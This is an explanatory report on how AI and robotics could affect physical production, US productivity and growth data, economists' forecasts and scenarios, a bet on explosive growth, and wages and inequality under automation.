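Abundance needs cheap machines that can do physical work. Software can design a house, but something still has to dig the foundations, lay the bricks and connect the pipes. If design, legal work and accounting make up 15 percent of a house's price and AI makes them free, the house gets only 15 percent cheaper. The same is true of food, care and energy, because someone or something has to pick the fruit, lift the patient and put up the power lines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that manufacturing, mining and construction make up about a quarter of world GDP and employ about a quarter of the world's workers. Farming, cooking, cleaning and nursing add to both shares.

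### How robots learn, and why hands lag behind words

For most of their history, industrial robots could neither see nor adapt. Engineers programmed every movement in advance, which was worthwhile only if the robot repeated it many thousands of times. Newer robots run a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and sends commands to the motors many times a second.

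Developers usually start training a robot with demonstrations, in which a person operates it by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. A neural network then learns to predict the operator's next movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Developers also train robots in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies can practice at once without damaging any hardware. They randomly vary the friction, weights and lighting so that the skills carry over to real machines. Simulation works better for walking than for handling cloth or cables, which are hard to simulate accurately. Videos of people doing chores are plentiful, but they don't record how hard a hand is squeezing.

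Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots trained on recorded demonstrations can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Three months after he wrote that, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The contrast illustrates Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is that many things people find hard, such as mathematics, are easy for machines, while machines struggle with movements that a small child makes without thinking.

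One explanation is that movement takes more computation than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for dexterous movement, at least a hundred times its figure for a language model's reasoning. But a single data-center chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so computation is probably not the whole problem.

The shortage of robot training data may matter more. Reading 10 trillion tokens of text would take a person about 500 million hours. A thousand people recording robot demonstrations full-time would need 250 years to collect that many hours. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of robot control, but no collection of recorded movement is as large as the text on the internet. Robots' mistakes are also harder to undo, since a robot can break a plate by dropping it, whereas an AI agent can discard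 a thousand failed proofs.

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects the gap to close once AI can do all remote work. Some of that work already demands real-time control and spatial reasoning, so an AI that had mastered it could also operate a robot. He adds that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery. But he also notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. The history is therefore good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work, but not that they can do it as quickly and cheaply as people.

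### Robots at work in 2026

About 5 million industrial robots now work in factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Their number grew 9 percent in 2025. At that rate, it doubles about every eight years. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

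Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide, in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), to more than 40,000 from China alone, in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, which means they would roughly double every year from 2026.

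Shipments are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do, though. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that many of those did no productive work because research institutions bought them or companies used them to generate training data. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were testing a handful or at most a few dozen in each plant. The federation, whose members have an interest in promoting robots, says that most humanoids do specialized work, often need a remote human operator and lack a strong business case, particularly in industry.

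Public demonstrations are a poor guide to paid work. At China's robot games in August 2026, humanoids ran and boxed, which takes impressive balance but doesn't show that a robot can do a useful job all day. The paid jobs that Gasgoo describes are more modest:

- More than 300 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot perform and lead educational tours at a theme park in Hengqin.
- Another 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA stores, for over 10 hours a day.
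- At a factory in Nanchang, an AgiBot robot on wheels inspects tablet computers and keeps up with the production line.

Only the last of these is manufacturing work, and engineers can arrange its setting around the robot. BMW is still only testing humanoids, though it is expanding its own tests in Spartanburg and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Ten hours on duty may also include a lot of human help. The best evidence of general ability would be how long robots work between interventions, and how often they succeed at household or factory tasks they haven't practiced. Robot makers have much less incentive to publish those numbers than sales figures.

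The data on robotaxis are better because California requires reporting. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has opened its service to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). City-by-city figures add up to more than 3,600 cars (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Over the third quarter, remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. Waymo also reported 6 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor.

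These are commercial operations, and the cars need so little help that one employee can look after many of them. They took a long time to build, though driving is a narrower task than housework. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Its cars still drive 48 percent of their California miles without a passenger, and earlier in 2026 the company kept them off freeways for more than two months.

### How one robot pays for the next

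More machines have always needed more people to run them, so the supply of labor has limited production. If robots could build robots, factories and power plants without human labor, that limit would disappear and physical production could keep doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. They expect it to follow an intelligence explosion and then a technology explosion, in which AI systems doing research make a century of progress in less than ten years.

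How fast a robot fleet could grow depends on how quickly each robot earns the price of another. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a robot costs $100,000, roughly the price of the best humanoids when they wrote, and replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock and takes no holidays, it does the work of five people, worth $250,000. Suppose that electricity, computing and repairs cost $25,000 a year, leaving $225,000. If the owner spends half of that on more robots, each robot buys 1.125 new ones a year. If robots last five years, the fleet also loses a fifth of its robots each year, so it grows at a rate of 1.125 − 0.2 = 0.925. With continuous reinvestment, the formula is:

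doubling time = 0.69 / (share reinvested × net yearly value / price − 1 / lifespan)

Here that is 0.69 / 0.925, or about nine months.

No robot on sale can do the work of five people. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that factory robots are still slower than people. If a robot works ten hours a day at half a person's speed, its work is worth about $52,000 a year, or $27,000 after the same running costs. The table compares the two levels of performance at robot prices of $100,000 and $30,000, the second being the price Binder uses for a mass-produced humanoid. In every row, the owner reinvests half and the robot lasts five years.

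| Price | Work done | Net value a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Around the clock, human speed | $225,000 | 9 months |
| $30,000 | Around the clock, human speed | $225,000 | 2.3 months |
| $100,000 | Ten hours a day, half speed | $27,000 | None; the fleet shrinks |
| $30,000 | Ten hours a day, half speed | $27,000 | 2.8 years |

Performance matters at least as much as price, since a cheap robot that can't do the job earns nothing. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-size one for $20,000. Mass production should bring prices down further. Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of total production, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robots followed the same curve, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would make them 97.5 percent cheaper.

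Even for capable robots, the first two rows are too optimistic as forecasts for a whole economy. As robots multiply, they compete with one another and the price of their work falls. They also need buildings, tools, materials and electricity, which the robot's price doesn't include. Binder's input-output tables include all of these. If all output were reinvested, the tables give a doubling time of about a year, even though his $30,000 robot would earn back its price in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

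### The early stages

The economy wouldn't reach these rates at once, because the automated factories don't exist yet. *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the manual work, and eventually molecular-scale machines do the building. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, with AI designing the robots and managing the people who make them.

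Binder has simulated the start of such a boom with the US tables, assuming that AI can already do people's cognitive work. In his simulation, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Even as production grows, physical goods become more expensive at first because investors outbid households for machinery and construction workers, and factories may even hire more people.

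MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that output could later double every few years or even months, and at its peak could double in days or weeks. They base the peak rate on biology, since fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week. The comparison is weak because fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to produce its own inputs, from refined metals to computer chips, before it can assemble anything.

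### Factories, power, minerals and permits

Construction is the most immediate limit. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse's fastest example, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months. In their illustration, automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years but devote only three-quarters of their capacity to it, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years, or grows 32 percent a year. That is much slower than the fastest rates in the table, but it would still count as explosive growth if it spread to the whole economy.

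Companies could build factories faster if they didn't need them to last. In an interview with Forethought, the research group where Moorhouse works, Binder discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would make sense in a fast-growing economy. When capital can double in a year or two, the extra money needed to make a building last 50 years would earn more if spent on another machine.

Energy would slow growth but not stop it. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

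The Earth has enough minerals for a large expansion of production, but mining them quickly would be difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising world energy use a hundredfold with solar power would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated resources. The continental crust contains thousands of times as much, mostly in concentrations too low to mine profitably now. On the same assumptions, even a tenfold rise would take 2 billion tons, or nearly 90 years of mining at the current rate of about 23 million tons a year. Binder answers that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. That argument addresses the cost of minerals but not the delay in getting them, since a new mine often takes more than a decade to open.

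Land is less of a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times the energy used today. They count all of the sunlight, but ordinary panels convert about a fifth of it, so the area needed could be nearer 10 percent of the oceans. However, Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take only somewhat more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose tenfold, the panels would cover about 1 percent of the ocean, an area slightly larger than India.

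Permits could delay all of this construction. Both papers argue that if most countries refused to allow rapid building, one that allowed it would soon overtake them. How soon depends on the country's initial share of world industry. A country with 1 percent that doubled its output every two years would need about 13 years to match everyone else combined, even if their output didn't grow. China, with about 30 percent of world manufacturing, would need less than three years at the same rate. The argument is therefore strong for a large industrial power but weak for a small country that hopes to attract robot factories. The small country would also have to import chips and machine tools from the countries it was overtaking.

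### A task that only people can do

Binder argues that if robots learned almost every physical job but people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining task. This is the general bottleneck argument with tasks in fixed proportions, and it assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task. If that took years of training, the shortage would come sooner.

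Bara gives a formal version of the case in which machines never learn the last task. He starts from a model by Restrepo in which AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and treats cognitive and physical work separately:

output = cognitive work^(1 − β) × physical work^β

The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on physical work. If an essential physical task cannot be automated, the amount of physical work depends on how many people do it. Without workers, both physical work and output are zero, however much computing power there is. In that case, workers in a competitive market keep a share β of all income.

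Growth can still be fast in this model. If β is 0.5, the workforce is constant, and cognitive work grows by 20 percent a year, then output grows by about 9.5 percent a year. This growth continues indefinitely because Bara's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work at one. With an elasticity below one, output would approach a ceiling.

The result also depends on the task being impossible to automate. If automating it only takes a great deal of computation, machines eventually take it over. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But AI computing capacity has recently doubled every seven months, and at that pace machines would take over physical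 work after about 16 years.

The human body does physical work such as nursing on roughly 100 watts, so physics probably doesn't rule out a machine that could do the same work. But a law requiring human nurses, or patients who insisted on them, could keep people just as necessary as a physical limit would.

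## What economic data and forecasts show

Output per hour of work in the United States is rising faster than in the 2010s, but only at about its average rate since 1947. If AI were already making the country much richer, output per hour would be rising much faster than in the past.

### US growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the rate was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government first estimated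 growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent.

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better sign of whether technology is making people richer. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
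| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The 4.9 percent quarter was the fastest since 2020, but the bureau had first estimated it at 3.6 percent, and one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Over longer periods, productivity growth has returned to its postwar average after a weak decade. AI can't explain all of that recovery, because the stronger period began three years before ChatGPT appeared. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the past year, so robots are not yet having a visible effect on overall factory productivity.

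### Building AI and using it

A data center can raise GDP when people build it and again when they use it. Construction counts as output even if nobody makes good use of the data center. The effect of building is easy to see in investment data. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent. Investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4 percent and in software at 9.6 percent, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

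The building boom adds less to GDP than the amount invested, because many of the chips come from abroad. Statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported equipment, the project adds $4 billion to US output. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that a surge in such imports held down growth in the third quarter. He also says that data centers displaced home building, which shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent. Wiseman attributes the decline to high mortgage rates instead. Both could be right if borrowing for data centers is helping to keep interest rates high.

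Construction also adds to GDP growth only while spending on it is rising. If companies spend $500 billion on data centers one year and $700 billion the next, the extra $200 billion adds to growth in the second year. If they spend $700 billion again in the third year, GDP stays higher, but construction adds nothing to its growth.

Lasting growth therefore has to come from using AI. The GDP categories don't isolate this effect, because they sort spending by type of product, and a gain from AI might appear in any industry. Adoption data give a rough idea of its size. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 in which 18 percent of firms used AI. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the share was 32 percent when weighted by employment.

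Those shares overstate how much work AI does, since a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only a few tasks. Based on what people use Claude for, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was relevant to about 14 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. They assume that people used AI for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work, and that AI raises productivity on this work by 35 to 57 percent. Multiplying these two figures, and allowing for labor's 60 percent share of income, gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.3 percent so far. That gain is too small to detect in statistics that move by a full percentage point between one estimate and the next.

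### Effects on firms and young workers

Studies of particular workplaces have found bigger effects than the national figures show. In one that Aghion and Bunel cite, as quoted by Cunningham, employees with an AI assistant were 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent more after three months. But in METR's trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools.

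Estimates based on people's conversations with AI tend to be much higher. Korinek and colleagues mention one that implies a fivefold gain on the tasks people bring to Claude. They assume a much smaller gain at present because field trials and data from leading firms support only about a quarter of that, measured in logarithms. A conversation may show how fast Claude produced a draft but not how long the user then spent checking and correcting it.

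The strongest evidence that AI affects jobs concerns workers early in their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes their main result as a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations after generative AI came into wide use. Older workers were much less affected. Pay in the exposed jobs rose, which would make sense if firms were hiring fewer beginners and relying more on experienced staff.

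A relative fall in employment is measured against a comparison group, so it can differ from the change in the number of jobs. If employment in the comparison group grew by 5 percent, a 13 percent relative fall would mean that employment in the exposed group fell by about 9 percent.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. Their data also covered which employers had adopted generative AI, and the decline was not clearly linked to adoption. If AI were replacing beginners, firms that used it should have cut back more than others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it isn't conclusive, since a firm that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring because it expects to use it soon or is losing business to a competitor that already does.

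Two other studies in the institute's review find little effect on the wider labor market. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the shares of workers in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI had stayed broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the lag, because interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies cut back on hiring.

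The American result for young workers is compatible with a stable mix of occupations. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce. If employers cut those jobs by 13 percent, total employment falls by about a quarter of a percent, which is hard to detect in national data. The evidence conflicts on the cause, and resolving this will take more studies that link each firm's use of AI to its hiring, as the Danish one does.

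### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, because companies have to retrain staff, reorganize work and rebuild their software to benefit from it. These changes take many hours of work, but statisticians count little of the result as output. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and their company assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent, although the five workers are creating something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new methods let them produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although the true improvement is 10 percent. In a comment to the Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago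 calls it possible, "even likely", that AI will follow this pattern, with early figures understating productivity growth and later ones overstating it.

Weak early data could mean that AI's effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun. Korinek and colleagues draw this conclusion from the muted labor-market data. Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about 30 years, and Goldman Sachs finds that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted it.

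A technology that never pays off could also produce the J-curve's early dip, so the dip is not evidence that a boom is coming. A better sign would be productivity rising first at the firms that adopted AI earliest and spent most on reorganizing around it.

### What economists expect if AI keeps improving

The Forecasting Research Institute and its coauthors, including an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, published the most detailed survey of expectations in March 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or in AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three levels of AI ability in 2030 and asked people how likely each was and how the economy would do under it. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

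| Scenario for 2030 | Examples | Economists' average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. | 39% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. | 47% | 2.6% a year |
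| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. | 14% | 3.3% a year |

Across all scenarios, the median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, both for 2025 to 2029 and for the late 2040s. That is slightly above the recent rate and above the roughly 2 percent that most government and private forecasters expect. With rapid AI progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, and the AI specialists expected 5.3 percent. Under the economists' forecast for rapid progress, the economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than at 2.5 percent growth. No group's median was close to 30 percent.

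Economists were much less sure about growth in the rapid scenario. Their typical range for the late 2040s, meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure, was 1 to 7 percent.

The economists mostly cited slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of power and chips, an aging population and trade wars to slow growth. Even so, 25 percent is a small gain from machines that outdo people at most tasks. In the task models described earlier, making half of all tasks almost free doubles output even if no task can substitute for another, provided that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The economists' forecast therefore implies that adoption would still be far from complete after 20 years, that many displaced workers would stay out of work, or that other problems would cancel much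 of the gain.

The survey has some weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the organizers had picked for being well known. The survey form prominently displayed past growth rates, which the institute acknowledges may have pulled the forecasts toward those rates. Most of 2026's AI progress came after the survey closed in February. Faster progress might not have changed the answers much, though. A separate panel that month gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

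### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Published forecasts differ far more than the answers of these economists do. Cunningham's collection includes estimates by Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, and Korinek and Suh, as well as Epoch AI's GATE model. They make very different assumptions about what AI will do:

| Forecast | Growth added by AI, percentage points a year | Assumption about AI |
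|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | Affects 10% of GDP, perhaps 15% within two decades |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | Cuts the cost of affected tasks by 30% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Could take over up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 (total growth) | Automates all work within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 (total growth) | Automates most work within two decades |

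Only the two forecasts that assume AI will do most or all human work predict explosive or nearly explosive growth. Cunningham attributes the differences between forecasts mainly to such assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

The institute reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of their spread, into its sources. For growth up to 2030, about 84 percent of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from economists giving different growth forecasts for the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely each scenario was.

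That last figure is small partly because these economists think AI progress makes little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. For someone who thinks rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7 to 20 percent raises the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. For someone who thinks it would add 27 points, the same change raises the forecast by 3.5 points. The institute also notes that people may have imagined different AI abilities under the same label, so some of what looks like disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI.

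Differing assumptions about AI explain most of the gap between Acemoglu and GATE. Moll and Imas think a capabilities explosion is already under way but still expect growth to stay below 10 percent, a forecast better explained by differing assumptions about the economy. This economic disagreement matters more as AI becomes more capable, because fewer people can doubt that it will be able to do the work.

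### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute published a model in September 2026 that makes such assumptions explicit. Like the models described earlier, it divides the economy into tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. It assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the model's three scenarios, and anyone can change the inputs on Anthropic's website.

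| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
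| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of all work. Productivity on that work more than doubles, which raises total factor productivity by 13 percent. Investors then find it profitable to add machines and computers, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. This extra capital accounts for more than half of the 32 percent rise in GDP.

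The result therefore depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3 percent more capital when its return, before depreciation, rises by 1 percent. Under that assumption, GDP would rise by 32 percent, and average wages would be 10 percent higher than without AI. If investors supplied only 1 percent more capital, GDP would rise by 21 percent, and average wages would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If they supplied unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would rise by 43 percent. The true response isn't known, but shortages of power and memory chips make the lower figures more plausible for the next few years.

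The model leaves out robots. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations ends up 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, because electricians and construction workers become scarce relative to everything else. Capable robots would weaken that effect while raising output further. Leaving them out is reasonable for 2030, since few robots now do general physical work, but it means the model can't be used to forecast the 2030s.

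The model also omits most of the ways in which faster research could speed up automation, so it can't produce explosive growth that feeds on itself. In the other direction, it leaves out recessions and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the model excludes the boost to demand from building data centers. It also reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data.

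All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and hardly diverge before 2028, so current GDP figures can't show which is most accurate. Data on the scenarios' inputs, AI capabilities, adoption and productivity gains, should show this sooner. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would reveal how fast these were growing. Adoption is probably the most useful to watch, because it rises from about 10 percent of the work AI can affect to 20 percent in the modest scenario and 60 percent in the extreme one.

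### A bet on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet made in August 2026 on whether something like the extreme scenario will happen. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, a recovery from a slump doesn't count. Only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

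MacAskill's side wins $240,000 if such growth happens and loses $60,000 if it doesn't. That side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, since 240,000 × 0.2 = 60,000 × 0.8. The bet makes financial sense for MacAskill's side if they think the chance is higher than that and for Moll's side if they think it is lower. The 20 percent is therefore not either side's forecast. MacAskill's side could believe the chance is 60 percent and Moll's side could believe it is 1 percent.

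The odds a bettor should accept also depend on how much the money will matter to them. If growth is explosive, most investors will be much richer, so an extra $100,000 will matter less to them. Someone who wants the money for personal use should therefore demand better odds to bet on explosive growth, and can accept slightly worse odds to bet against it. This applies less to MacAskill, because any money he wins will go to charities working on AI safety and similar risks.

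MacAskill's side would narrowly win under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Moll and Ho would win if growth were 5 percent a year, near the top of the range Moll and Imas consider reasonable, even though the average American would be about 40 percent richer after seven years. Moll and Ho would also win if explosive growth began in 2034.

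## Who would receive the gains and what would stay scarce

High output brings abundance only if most people have a claim on it. For most people, that claim is a wage, which automation could weaken.

### Wages when machines can do the same work

No employer will pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same work. If a machine keeps a shop's accounts for $2 an hour, a bookkeeper can earn more only by doing something the machine can't. As long as there is enough such work, automation tends to raise wages, because cheap machine output makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. Once there is too little of that work to occupy everyone, some people have to compete with machines directly. They will also seek the better-paid jobs that machines can't do, which lowers pay in those jobs too.

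Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model where wages turn. They assume that a person and a unit of machinery are equally good at any task both can do. In one of their examples, there is enough machinery to do the work of ten people for each actual worker, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2. Their formula gives these results, relative to an economy in which machines can do nothing:

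| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this example, wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by 85 percent while output keeps growing. Machines supply ten-elevenths of the capacity for work. When they can also do ten-elevenths of the tasks, people are no longer scarcer than machines, and both earn the same. If machines supplied only half the capacity, this would happen when they could do half the tasks.

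More investment in machinery therefore protects wages, at least until machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment in four scenarios, with an elasticity of 0.5:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; growth reaches 18% a year |
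| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left for people | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The inputs to both AGI scenarios imply that the wage ends up about 64 percent below its starting level. It then stays flat while output grows by 18 percent a year.

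The flat wage assumes that other technology stays fixed. If machines also speed up research, better technology raises wages along with other incomes, and a worker could receive a tiny share of national income and still live well. Scarce raw materials push wages down. If 10 percent of income goes to minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even with business as usual. Slowing automation would help workers in the AGI scenarios, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

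Average pay can be a misleading guide to who receives the gains. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labor income can shrink near full automation while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. For example, if 100 people earn $60,000 each and later only 20 of them have jobs, at $90,000 each, average pay among those employed has risen by 50 percent while total pay has fallen by 70 percent.

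### When most income comes from capital

As labor's share of income shrinks, more goes to the owners of machines, chips, buildings and companies. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that inequality would then keep growing unless governments stepped in. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that large fortunes tend to outgrow small ones because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when extra capital lowered returns and raised wages because more tools were of little use without more workers to use them. Machines that can work without people would remove that check on inequality.

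Ownership in the United States is already very unequal. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, and Trammell and Patel expect houses to gain little value from automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could settle around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

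Differences in saving and returns would widen the gap further. Suppose one family earns 20 percent a year on its wealth and reinvests four-fifths of that, while another earns 15 percent and reinvests half. After 30 years the first family is 86 times as rich as it was and the second about 9 times. Both live far better, but the ratio between their fortunes has grown tenfold. Small investors also have trouble buying into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Without wages to save from, people who inherited nothing would have little chance of catching up.

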